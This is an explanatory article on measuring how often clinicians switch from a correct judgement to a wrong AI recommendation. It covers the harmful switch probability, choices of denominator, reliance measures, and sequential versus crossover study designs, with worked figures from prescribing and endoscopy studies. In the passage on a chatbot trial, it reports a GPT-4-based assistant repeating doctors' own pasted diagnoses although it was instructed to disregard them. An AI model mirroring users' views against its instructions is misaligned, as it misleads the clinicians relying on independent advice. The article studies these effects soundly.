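# How often clinicians abandon a correct judgement for a wrong AI recommendation, and how to estimate it

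## What happens when wrong advice meets a correct judgement

A clinical decision-support system is software that helps doctors and other health professionals decide what to do for a patient. Some check prescriptions, others suggest diagnoses, and many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret scans, tissue slides or endoscopy videos. These systems generally improve clinicians' decisions, but their recommendations are sometimes wrong, and a clinician who already had the right answer may abandon it for the wrong one. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have tried to measure how often this happens. Their figures differ widely, partly because they have counted different things.

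Suppose a 33-year-old man visits his general practitioner (GP) with low mood and asks for medication. He is tearful, wakes in the night, has lost weight and has moderately high blood pressure. The GP chooses fluoxetine, a common antidepressant. A decision-support program then recommends duloxetine, which is unsuitable for people with high blood pressure, and the GP changes the prescription.

The patient is fictional and comes from one of the twenty written cases that Goddard (2012) used to test 26 British GPs in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. One of the six people who piloted the study described being "persuaded" to switch from fluoxetine to duloxetine, with "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

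### Three facts about every reading

The final prescription alone does not reveal what went on. The GP might have chosen duloxetine with no prompting at all. To classify a reading, meaning one clinician's handling of one case, a researcher needs three facts:

- whether the unaided judgement was right (the answer the clinician gives, or would give, without seeing the recommendation)
- whether the AI's recommendation was right
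- whether the final judgement was right (the answer the clinician gives after seeing the recommendation)

An answer is "right" if it agrees with the reference standard, which the researcher uses to score both the clinician and the AI. Goddard used British prescribing guidance. In imaging studies, the standard is often a pathologist's examination of the tissue.

One study has published a count for each of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no facts. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer and its precursors in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can turn cancerous. The endoscopists assessed the videos in two rounds, one with an AI system and one without.

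| Unaided judgement | AI | Final judgement | What happened | Readings in Roser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Both right throughout | 629 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Clinician drops a right answer that the AI supported | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Clinician holds firm against wrong advice | 50 |
| **Right** | **Wrong** | **Wrong** | **Harmful switch** | **20** |
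| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial switch | 86 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Clinician stays wrong despite right advice | 154 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Clinician finds the right answer despite wrong advice | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared mistake | 79 |

The row in bold is the kind of event that happened to the man with depression. It can only happen in an at-risk reading, one where the unaided judgement is right and the AI is wrong. Of the 1,034 readings, 70 were at risk. The endoscopists kept their correct judgement in 50 of these and switched to the AI's wrong one in 20. The harmful switch probability, written θ, is the chance that a clinician switches in an at-risk reading.

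The bold row can include changes that are not harmful switches. A harmful switch means that the clinician took up *the AI's* wrong answer, but the table shows only that the final answer was wrong. The two are the same when a case has just two possible answers, such as cancerous change or none. In prescribing, however, a GP who abandons fluoxetine after the AI recommends duloxetine might choose some other unsuitable drug, which is a right-to-wrong change but not a harmful switch. A study with open-ended answers therefore has to record the answers themselves as well as whether they were correct.

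### Automation bias, and where the idea came from

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

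Automation bias is a tendency, whereas a harmful switch is an event, and one can occur without the other more often than researchers acknowledge. A clinician may think hard about a wrong recommendation, find it plausible and abandon a correct judgement, and nobody would call that a failure to check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, defines automation bias as the acceptance of "negative consultations", the older clinical name for cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. This definition is very useful because researchers can count such cases, but the count does not show why the pathologist changed the answer.

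The idea came out of aviation research. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments she planned with the NASA researcher Kathleen Mosier and separates two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when a GP overlooks a dangerous drug interaction because no warning appeared. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong directive from the aid without checking it or despite contradictory information, as when a GP prescribes duloxetine to the man with high blood pressure because the program recommended it.

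In one experiment, 80 students carried out a simulated flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although Skitka had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate. Only one of them obeyed none. The aided group still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84.

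Doctors encountered this problem with diagnostic consultation programs, which take a doctor's findings about a patient and return a list of possible diagnoses. In 1999 Friedman and colleagues tested two of them, Quick Medical Reference and Iliad. According to Goddard, they noticed that doctors replaced a correct diagnosis of their own with a wrong one from the program in 6% of cases, while the program led doctors to add the correct diagnosis in 12%.

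Most harmful switches are what Skitka calls errors of commission, with the added condition that the person had the right answer first. Skitka did not record what each student would have done without the aid, so the 3.92 is a count of wrong directives obeyed, and it is unknown how many of them displaced a correct judgement. A few harmful switches look more like Skitka's other kind of error, omission. For example, an endoscopist might see a suspicious patch, then wrongly decide that it is harmless because the AI did not mark it.

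### Events that resemble a harmful switch

Shared mistakes are the most common source of confusion. In a shared mistake, the clinician was wrong before the advice arrived, the AI was also wrong, and the final answer is wrong. The outcome looks the same as a harmful switch. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe a "traditional view" based only on the AI's advice and the final decision, which therefore counts both events as over-reliance. On this view, the endoscopy data contain 99 cases of over-reliance, but in 79 of them the clinician was already wrong before the advice.

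Casolin and colleagues object that, without an unaided answer, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the advice from what would have happened anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the narrower point that nobody can infer reliance when the first decision and the advice agree. Researchers still use the traditional view despite these objections. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed. In twenty of the 22, people decided in more than one step, so some of the researchers who ran them may already have the first answers that a stricter count needs.

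Wrong advice can also do harm when the clinician is already wrong. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns of confirmation bias, in which a clinician gives less scrutiny to an AI output that fits an existing suspicion. An AI output that matches a wrong diagnosis may cut short the second look that would have corrected it. This harm is different from abandoning a correct judgement and needs to be measured separately.

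Clinicians would also sometimes switch to a wrong answer without the AI, because people who judge the same case twice do not always give the same answer. The endoscopy table offers a rough check on this. In 640 readings, the endoscopist's first judgement and the AI's were both right. The endoscopist still ended up wrong in 11 of them, which following the AI cannot explain. Roser and colleagues attribute the 11 to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust automated advice, but ordinary inconsistency between two viewings would explain at least some of them just as well. Presumably a few of the 20 apparent harmful switches are also slips of this kind. The share could be higher than 11 in 640 suggests, since the videos that fooled the AI were probably harder for people too.

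In those 11 readings, endoscopists changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. These changes make up 9% of the 122 changes of answer in either direction, but the paper's abstract wrongly describes them as 9% of initially correct diagnoses. The AI was right in all 11, so the 9% includes no switches to a wrong AI recommendation and should not be quoted as the rate of such switches.

A before-and-after comparison is not enough because it leaves out whether the advice was right. Goddard sorted the GPs' answers into wrong-wrong, wrong-right, right-wrong and right-right, a scheme taken from an earlier study of online information retrieval. The 27 right-to-wrong answers in that table may all be harmful switches, but the table alone cannot show this.

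In many experiments, the clinician sees the recommendation before forming any view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a well-known example by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy among the least experienced readers fell from about 80% to about 20%. But each radiologist rated each mammogram only once, with the suggestion already in view, so we can't tell which of those who rated a mammogram wrongly would have got it right alone.

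Measurements add a complication of their own, because a clinician can move part of the way. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside it. Say a pathologist first answers 30%, sees 60% and settles on 45%. The usual index for this is the weight of advice, the distance the person moved divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice:

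weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5

On this scale, zero means that the pathologist ignored the advice and one means that they fully adopted it. Psychologists call the pull towards a number one has just seen "anchoring". If the pathologist's original estimate of 30% was close enough to the truth to count as right and the revised estimate of 45% is not, wrong advice has made a right answer wrong, even though the pathologist never adopted the AI's figure. Whether that counts as a harmful switch depends on how much error the study tolerates and how close an estimate must be to the AI's figure to count as adopting it. Researchers should set both limits before they collect data.

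### A warning about "override"

In papers on clinical alerts, an override usually means that a clinician dismisses an alert and carries on, which is the opposite of a harmful switch. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the word in a similar sense, for people who reject AI advice when it is wrong. But Roser and colleagues write of examiners who override their own clinical judgement, and Rosbach and colleagues of system output that overrides an accurate human judgement. A high override rate can therefore be good or bad, depending on how the paper defines the term. Dismissing an alert can also be a mistake. Goddard calls ignoring correct advice an error of dismissal.

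The harmful switch has several names. Besides "negative consultation", it is called "incorrect AI reliance" and "detrimental over-reliance", which Casolin and colleagues compare in a table. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls it simply "over-reliance". It is safer to look for the three facts than for the label.

### What a clinician's review is worth

Hospitals and regulators rely heavily on clinicians as a safeguard. AHRQ describes a shift from producing diagnoses to reviewing AI output, which makes each clinician the "final filter" before the patient. It adds that this arrangement assumes people review AI output well and consistently, which they do not always do. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) connects the same concern to the World Health Organization's principle that final decisions should remain with humans. A doctor who defers to the system when independent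 judgement would have reached the right answer follows that principle only formally.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often clinicians abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. In Goddard's study, the GPs got 262 of 520 prescriptions right before advice and 303 after it, but these totals don't show the 27 correct answers they changed to wrong ones. A hospital that compared only the totals would correctly conclude that the program helps, but it would not know how well its doctors catch the program's errors.

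In the endoscopy data, the AI was wrong in 154 readings. The endoscopists' final answer was right in 55 of these, and would have been right in 75 if they had kept every correct initial judgement. In the other 79, the endoscopist was wrong from the start, so keeping the initial judgement would not have helped the patient.

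## Choosing the right denominator

A researcher who has counted harmful switches still has to divide the count by something. Published studies have variously used all the readings, the readings in which the clinician started out right, and the readings in which the AI was wrong. Only the at-risk readings give θ. Write U for the unaided judgement, A for the AI's recommendation, F for the final judgement and T for the correct answer according to the reference standard. Then

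θ = P(F = A | U = T, A ≠ T)

The vertical bar means "given that", so θ is the probability that the clinician ends up with the AI's answer, given that the unaided judgement was correct and the AI's recommendation was wrong.

### Two versions of θ

U is ambiguous. It can stand for the answer the clinician recorded before seeing the advice, or for the answer the clinician would have given on this occasion if there had been no AI. These lead to two versions of θ:

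- observed θ = P(F = A | the recorded first answer was correct, the AI was wrong)
- counterfactual θ = P(F = A | the clinician would have been correct this time without the AI, the AI was wrong)

Researchers can directly count only the observed version, because no clinician can handle the same case on the same occasion both with and without the AI. But hospitals usually want to know the counterfactual version, since it concerns what the AI changed.

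The observed θ and the counterfactual θ can differ a lot when clinicians are inconsistent. Suppose an endoscopist working alone judges a certain kind of video correctly nine times in ten. The endoscopist judges one such video correctly, then watches it again two weeks later with an AI that gets it wrong. If the two judgements are independent and the endoscopist ignores the AI completely, the second answer will still be wrong one time in ten. If there are only two possible answers, that wrong answer will match the AI's. The observed θ is then 10%, although the counterfactual θ is zero.

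An answer recorded just before the advice appears is a better guide to what the clinician would have decided without it. But the clinician still gets a second chance to think, and might have changed the answer without any advice. Goddard tried to limit this "second look" effect by stopping GPs from rereading a case once they had seen the advice. This made the task less realistic, because GPs at work can always go back to the notes. Goddard also acknowledged that some GPs may have switched from a right answer to a wrong one simply because they were unsure.

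If clinicians see the AI's answer from the outset, there is no first answer to record, and only the counterfactual version makes sense.

### One study, four rates

Goddard's prescribing study shows how much the denominator matters. A mailing to about 3,000 British GPs and some personal contacts yielded only 26 GPs who finished the study, although the sample-size calculation called for 72. Each GP worked through 20 written cases in random order, ten of medium difficulty and ten hard. For every case, the GP typed a prescription, rated their confidence in it, saw the program's advice and could then type a new one.

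The program was a simulation, so Goddard controlled when it was wrong. Each GP received wrong advice on three medium cases and three hard ones, which the software picked at random. The advice was wrong in 156 of the 520 readings.

| Before advice | After advice | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 |
| Right | Wrong | 27 |
| Wrong | Right | 68 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 |

Before receiving advice, the 26 GPs were right in 262 readings. They then changed from right to wrong 27 times, and 15 of them did so at least once. Those 27 changes give four quite different rates. The endoscopy data from Roser and colleagues, which include 20 apparent harmful switches, allow the same four calculations.

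| Denominator | Goddard | Roser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 27 of 520 = 5.2% | 20 of 1,034 = 1.9% |
| Clinician right at first | 27 of 262 = 10.3% | 20 of 710 = 2.8% |
| AI wrong | 27 of 156 = 17.3% | 20 of 154 = 13.0% |
| **Clinician right at first and AI wrong** | **27 of about 79 = 34%** | **20 of 70 = 29%** |

The GPs look nearly three times as prone to harmful switches as the endoscopists on the first row, but the two groups are close on the last. Most of the apparent difference comes from how many chances each group had to make the mistake. Goddard's program was wrong 30% of the time, compared with 15% for the endoscopy AI. The endoscopists were also often wrong on the same videos as the AI, so they had no correct judgement to abandon in those cases.

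Goddard's thesis abstract gives the headline figure, 5.2%, as the rate of automation bias "of all cases at a CDSS accuracy rate of 70%" (a CDSS is a clinical decision-support system). This figure depends on how often the program was wrong. If it had been wrong in 10% of cases, the same GPs with the same θ would have produced a rate of about 1.7%. If it had been wrong in half of them, the rate would have been about 8.7%.

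Goddard describes the 17.3% as the share of incorrect advice that GPs followed, which isn't quite right. Some GPs presumably started with a wrong prescription and either switched to the program's wrong answer or already agreed with it. They also followed incorrect advice, but their cases are among the 190 readings that were wrong throughout.

### How solid is the 34%?

The figure of 79 at-risk readings is an estimate, because Goddard's table does not separate cases with right advice from cases with wrong advice. Wrong advice was assigned to cases at random, so the GPs should have been right at first about as often in those cases as in the rest. Three in ten readings had wrong advice, and three-tenths of the 262 initially correct readings is 78.6. The true number could easily be ten higher or lower by chance, which would make the rate 30% with 89 at-risk readings or 39% with 69.

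The count of 27 is also uncertain. If some of these changes came after correct advice, they were not harmful switches, and 34% is too high. The endoscopists abandoned a right answer that the AI supported in 11 of 640 readings. If the GPs did so equally often, about three of the 27 changes would not count, and θ would be around 30%. It would be lower still if any GP gave up a suitable drug for an unsuitable one that the program had not recommended.

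Goddard's marking of the first answers is also a problem. Some GPs named the right drug but left out the dose. Goddard marked such an answer as right if the GP then accepted a wrong dose from the program, and as wrong if the GP then added the correct dose, reasoning that the direction of the change mattered more than an absolute standard. The same incomplete prescription could therefore count as right or wrong depending on what the GP did next, and a denominator should never depend on the outcome. Three experts checked a random sample of 20 cases and largely agreed with the marking, but they had also seen both answers. It is better to have someone mark the first answers without seeing the final ones.

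These GPs seem to have given up roughly three in ten of their correct prescriptions when the program's advice contradicted them, though the margin of error is wide.

The same method gives a rate for beneficial switches. The GPs were wrong at first in 258 readings, and the advice should have been right in about 181 of these. They went from wrong to right 68 times, or about 38% of the 181. They therefore took good advice only slightly more often than bad advice (38% against 34%). The raw counts of 68 and 27 make them look much better at telling the two apart, mainly because the program was right 70% of the time. Goddard reached a similar conclusion by another route. Of the 95 changes that affected correctness, 28% were for the worse, which is about what one would expect if the GPs took advice without regard to its quality.

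### Converting a published rate

A reader can often recover θ from a paper that divides by all readings:

θ = (harmful switches ÷ all readings) ÷ [P(AI wrong) × P(unaided correct | AI wrong)]

The part in square brackets is the share of readings that were at risk, which is how often the AI was wrong multiplied by how often the clinician was right in those readings. For Goddard's study, the formula gives 0.052 ÷ (0.30 × 0.504) = 0.34.

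The last term is easy to get wrong, because papers usually report clinicians' accuracy over all cases, and their accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong may be much lower. The two are about equal in Goddard's study because of the random assignment, but they can differ widely with a real AI. The endoscopists' first judgement was right in 69% of all readings but in only 45% of those where the AI was wrong. The correct figure, 45%, gives a θ of 29%, whereas the overall accuracy gives 19%.

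For the conversion to work, a paper has to report three numbers:

- how many readings had a wrong recommendation
- in how many of those the clinician's unaided judgement was correct
- in how many of *those* the clinician ended up with the AI's answer

If the second number is missing, the reader can work out a minimum for θ by treating every reading with wrong advice as at risk. For Goddard's GPs, the minimum is 17% if all 27 changes were real harmful switches. If the first number is missing as well, the rate is very hard to interpret. Goddard compared the 5.2% with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier clinical studies, but noted that those papers did not discuss how reliable their decision aids were. Studies that found 6% and 11% could therefore have had the same θ.

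Researchers still divide by all readings, as Rosbach and colleagues did to get their 7% for pathologists. Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does the same with trials when it compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Members of the public switched to incorrect AI advice in 143 of 1,592 trials, or 9.0%, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Both percentages depend on how often the advice was wrong and how often each group was right to begin with, so we can't tell from them whether the public had a higher θ than the cadets.

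The all-readings rate is still useful for measuring how often harmful switches happened with a particular AI and a particular mix of cases. But it does not carry over to an AI with a different error rate.

### Measures from human-computer interaction research

Researchers in human-computer interaction have developed measures of how people use AI advice, and some are similar to θ. The names are unreliable because researchers use the same name for measures with different denominators. The table applies the main measures to the endoscopy data, treating each video as having two possible answers.

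| Measure | What it counts | Out of which readings | Endoscopy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answer matches the AI's | All | 814 of 1,034 = 79% |
| Switch fraction (broad) | Any change of answer | All | 122 of 1,034 = 12% |
| Switch fraction (narrow) | Changes to the AI's answer | First answer differs from the AI's | 106 of 310 = 34% |
| Over-reliance (broad) | Final answer matches the AI's | AI wrong | 99 of 154 = 64% |
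| Over-reliance (narrow) | Changes to the AI's answer | AI wrong and first answer differs from it | 20 of 70 = 29% |
| Relative self-reliance | Final answer correct | First answer correct and AI wrong | 50 of 70 = 71% |
| Relative AI reliance | Final answer correct | First answer wrong and AI right | 86 of 240 = 36% |
| Weight of advice | How far an estimate moves towards the AI's | First estimate differs from the AI's | Needs numerical answers |

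Agreement is the crudest of these measures because it counts people who already shared the AI's view along with people who relied on it, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. The switch fraction avoids this problem, but it has two definitions. Raees and Papangelis define it as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, count only switches to the AI's answer when the person initially disagreed with it. Neither definition distinguishes correct AI advice from wrong advice.

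The two kinds of over-reliance are the most dangerous pair to confuse, because in the endoscopy data one is more than twice the other. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) uses the broad version, which ignores the first answer and so works even when people see the advice before they answer, as some of the study's participants did. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) uses the narrow version. Thirteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured over-reliance in some form, so a reader needs to check the definition each time the term appears.

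Relative self-reliance has the same denominator as θ. It measures how often the person's final answer was right among the at-risk readings, those in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. One minus this measure is the share of at-risk readings that ended in a wrong answer, which equals θ when there are only two possible answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the measure, together with relative AI reliance, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas.

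Schemmer's two measures belong together because θ alone cannot distinguish a clinician who follows nearly all advice from one who follows little but chooses badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how likely people are to follow the AI from how well they can tell when they should. In a study by Casolin and colleagues, people accepted more of the AI's correct advice when its explanations included examples than when they were based on features of the case, but they kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow advice in general, rather than better at judging it.

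### When there are more than two possible answers

If a case has only two possible answers, a clinician who disagrees with a wrong AI must be right. Most diagnoses have more than two possible answers, so a clinician can disagree with a wrong AI and also be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason ran one experiment in which members of the public answered science questions with two options, and another in which doctors chose among four diagnoses. Their narrow measure of over-reliance equals θ only in the first experiment.

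Without the AI, the doctors were right 74% of the time. So for every 100 wrong recommendations, the doctor would have started with the right diagnosis in about 74 cases and a wrong one in 26. The AI was simulated and chose its wrong answers at random from the three wrong options, so it would have matched the doctor's wrong diagnosis in about nine of the 26. In the other 17, the doctor would have disagreed with the AI but also been wrong. Counting every initial disagreement therefore gives a denominator of 91 readings, and in nearly a fifth of them the doctor had no correct judgement to abandon.

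Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. These figures are probably somewhat higher than θ, because doctors who are already wrong may well be less sure of themselves, and unsure people switch more readily. Goddard's GPs, for instance, rated their confidence at an average of 3.8 out of 6 before decisions they changed and 4.5 before those they kept.

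Doctors who abandon a correct diagnosis may adopt the AI's wrong one or a different wrong one. Suppose that in 100 at-risk readings, 70 doctors keep the right diagnosis, 24 adopt the AI's wrong one and six switch to a third diagnosis that is also wrong. Then θ is 24%, but the right-to-wrong rate is 30%. The advice may still have harmed the six readings if it made those doctors doubt the right answer and look for another. A study should report both figures, and "one minus relative self-reliance" gives only the larger one.

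A prescribing decision may have several right answers, so a GP can move from one suitable drug to another without doing any harm. Of the 117 prescriptions that Goddard's GPs changed, 22 were either right both before and after the change or wrong both times. When several answers are acceptable, the condition "U = T" in the definition has to mean that the unaided judgement was one of them.

When some answers are acceptable but not the best, the denominator depends on whether they count as wrong. Swaroop and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to fictional aliens, using a set of rules for each one. The AI was set to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Their over-reliance measure includes people who gave the same second-best answer as the AI, so its denominator is about 40% of the puzzles. If they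 had treated any correct medicine as right, it would have been about 20%. Someone who changes from the best medicine to the second-best has made a harmful switch only if second-best answers count as wrong.

Chatbots make this harder. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model may give arguments for two options at once or recommend neither, and that its influence can build up over many exchanges. They suggest tracking how people's reliance changes during the conversation. To estimate θ for a doctor who consults a chatbot, a study would have to record the doctor's diagnosis before and after the conversation and define clearly what counts as the chatbot's recommendation.

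### When the answer is a number

Numerical estimates are rarely exactly right, so researchers need a rule for which ones count as correct. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. This makes clinical sense because a common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. A pathologist who overestimates the percentage may send a sample with too few tumour cells for a test that then wrongly comes back negative.

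A threshold also turns a scale into a choice between two answers. If the AI's estimate is on the wrong side of 25% and the pathologist moves theirs from the right side to the wrong side, the pathologist has adopted the AI's answer for the purposes of the test, even if the two percentages differ.

The disadvantage is that a change counts only if it crosses the 25% threshold, regardless of its size. Suppose the true value is 22%, and a pathologist estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 26%. That is a harmful switch, although the estimate moved by only six points. If the true value is 60% and the pathologist goes from 58% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 27%, the new estimate is badly wrong, but it does not count as a harmful switch because every number is above 25%. A study with many samples close to 25% could therefore find more harmful switches than one with few, even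 if the pathologists were equally easy to sway. Rosbach and colleagues partly address this by also measuring how far from the truth the pathologists ended up when they made a harmful switch.

Weight of advice needs no threshold, and Ibrahim and colleagues identify it as the only common measure of reliance that extends to numerical estimates. But it does not reflect whether the advice was right. A pathologist who moves halfway towards the AI's estimate scores 0.5 whether that estimate is excellent or terrible. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which GPs judging cancer risk had an average weight of advice of about 0.54, compared with about 0.3 in research on advice generally. That average does not show how often the AI's advice made the GPs' estimates worse. Calculating the weight of advice for at-risk readings alone would be more informative.

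It also has some technical problems. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it falls outside the range from zero to one when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. Researchers often replace such values with zero or one. Rosbach and colleagues instead use a version that always stays in range:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

They acknowledge that this version loses the direction of the change. Suppose a pathologist first says 30%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then goes down to 15%. The ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, which correctly shows a move away from the AI. The alternative gives 15 ÷ (45 + 15) = 0.25, which looks like mild reliance on it. If researchers publish the first estimate, the AI's estimate, the final estimate and the true value for every reading, others can apply a different threshold or measure.

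## Recording the same clinician's judgement with and without AI

To count at-risk readings, a researcher has to know what the clinician would have answered without the AI. Two study designs can measure this in the same clinician. In a sequential design, the clinician records an answer, sees the AI's recommendation straight away and may revise the answer. In a crossover design, the clinician reads the same cases in two sessions some weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. Both designs give an observed θ, but they have different weaknesses and correspond to different ways of using AI in a clinic.

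### Answering before the advice appears

In a sequential study, each case goes through three steps:

1. The clinician examines the case with no AI output on the screen and records an answer.
2. The software locks that answer and shows the recommendation.
3. The clinician keeps or changes the answer, and the software stores the final version next to the first.

Goddard's study of GPs used this design. Because the first answer is so recent, the observed θ should be close to the counterfactual one. But this estimate applies to a workflow in which clinicians always answer before seeing the AI's output. θ may well be higher in a hospital that displays the output as soon as a scan opens, because clinicians who have to answer first may think harder about the case and may be reluctant to abandon their answer.

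*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two workflows. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, and the other eight had to record provisional answers before seeing it. The final answers matched the AI's for 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

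They also reported accuracy separately for right and wrong AI output, using the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its output immediately gave correct answers 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who answered first. When the AI was right, those who saw its output immediately did better, at 96% compared with 94%. Answering first therefore seems to protect against bad advice but also to lose some of the benefit of good advice. The four-point gap is no larger than its standard error, though, so the size of the protection is very uncertain.

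The experiment gives little support to the idea that committing to an answer makes people think harder. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per X-ray on average, and the radiologists who answered first were less inclined to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. More careful thought should mainly have helped them reject the wrong output. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which fits better with defending an answer they had already given. They may also have agreed less because the AI could not influence their first look at the image.

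The clinicians revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. Those revisions amount to about 5% of the answers that initially disagreed with the AI. The form may partly explain why there were so few, since revising an answer meant going back into a list of 33 findings that they had just completed. An estimate of θ from such a study could be low because revising is tedious.

Experiments with lay people have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues found people relied less on wrong advice when they answered before seeing it, and that Green and Chen found answering first led to slightly better predictions overall. An earlier experiment by Fogliato found no difference between answering first and seeing the advice first.

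The largest comparison among doctors used a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for diagnosis. The 27 doctors who saw the chatbot's analysis first scored 85% on average, and the 43 who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). The chatbot alone scored nearly 90%, and doctors without it scored 75%, so doctors it influenced more should have scored higher. The 8.9-point difference therefore also suggests that advice influences doctors more when they see it first. The trial did not separate right advice from wrong,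 so we can't use it to estimate how much θ differed.

The two experiments had results in the same direction, and a sequential study probably underestimates θ for a clinic that shows the AI's answer immediately. Neither experiment is precise enough to provide a correction factor.

### When the first answer changes the advice

The chatbot trial also revealed a problem that did not arise with older decision aids. Doctors who answered first pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the chatbot tended to repeat them, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases. The chatbot's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% where the chatbot had gone first.

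This is a serious flaw for estimating θ. A doctor's correct diagnosis may steer the chatbot towards the same answer, leaving fewer readings in which a doctor who was right receives wrong advice. Those readings may also be unusual, because the chatbot gave a wrong diagnosis even with the right one in its input. Generating the advice from the case alone, and storing it before the model receives the doctor's answer, would avoid both problems. The software should also enforce the order of steps, because six of the 43 doctors in this group did not always follow the instructions.

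### Does asking for a revision invite one?

A sequential study may instead produce too many switches. A doctor who is asked whether to change an answer they have just given may take this as a hint that it was wrong. The hint is strongest if doctors are asked only when the AI disagrees with them.

Everett and colleagues required doctors who had answered first to revise or keep their answers. Fourteen of these doctors had no conversation with the chatbot beyond the required input, yet all made some change. Across the 146 cases in this group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 and fell in 12 (8%). This 8% is not θ, because the denominator includes all cases and a score can fall without the doctor adopting a mistake from the chatbot.

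The veterinary radiologists could also revise every answer but rarely did, so an invitation to revise does not always lead to switching. Some of the contrast may arise because doctors find it easier to add to a written answer with several parts than to change a yes to a no, which means admitting a mistake.

Researchers can measure the effect of inviting clinicians to reconsider by asking them, for a random share of readings, to look again and confirm or change their answer without seeing any advice. If clinicians change 4% of their correct answers to wrong ones under these conditions, researchers should not attribute a similar rate of such changes in the rest of the study to the AI. They should also word the question the same way in every case, including those where the AI's recommendation matches the clinician's answer.

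### Reading the same cases twice, weeks apart

A crossover study collects the two judgements in separate sessions, so clinicians don't have to commit to an answer right before seeing the AI's output. In one session, they read a set of cases without the AI. In the other, they read the same cases in a different order, with the AI's output on the screen from the start. The researcher matches the two answers by clinician and case. An interval between the sessions, called the washout, gives clinicians time to forget the cases.

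The assisted session resembles a clinic that shows the AI's output immediately, so this design is attractive for systems that people will use that way. However, the unaided answer may be weeks old, so the observed θ reflects the clinician's ordinary inconsistency as well as the effect of the advice.

Washouts vary in length. *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* used more than 14 days, citing guidelines from the College of American Pathologists. It also showed each image at a different angle each time, which should make it harder to recognise. *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy* tested whether knowing a patient's smear result changes how doctors interpret images of the cervix, and allowed six weeks to reduce recall.

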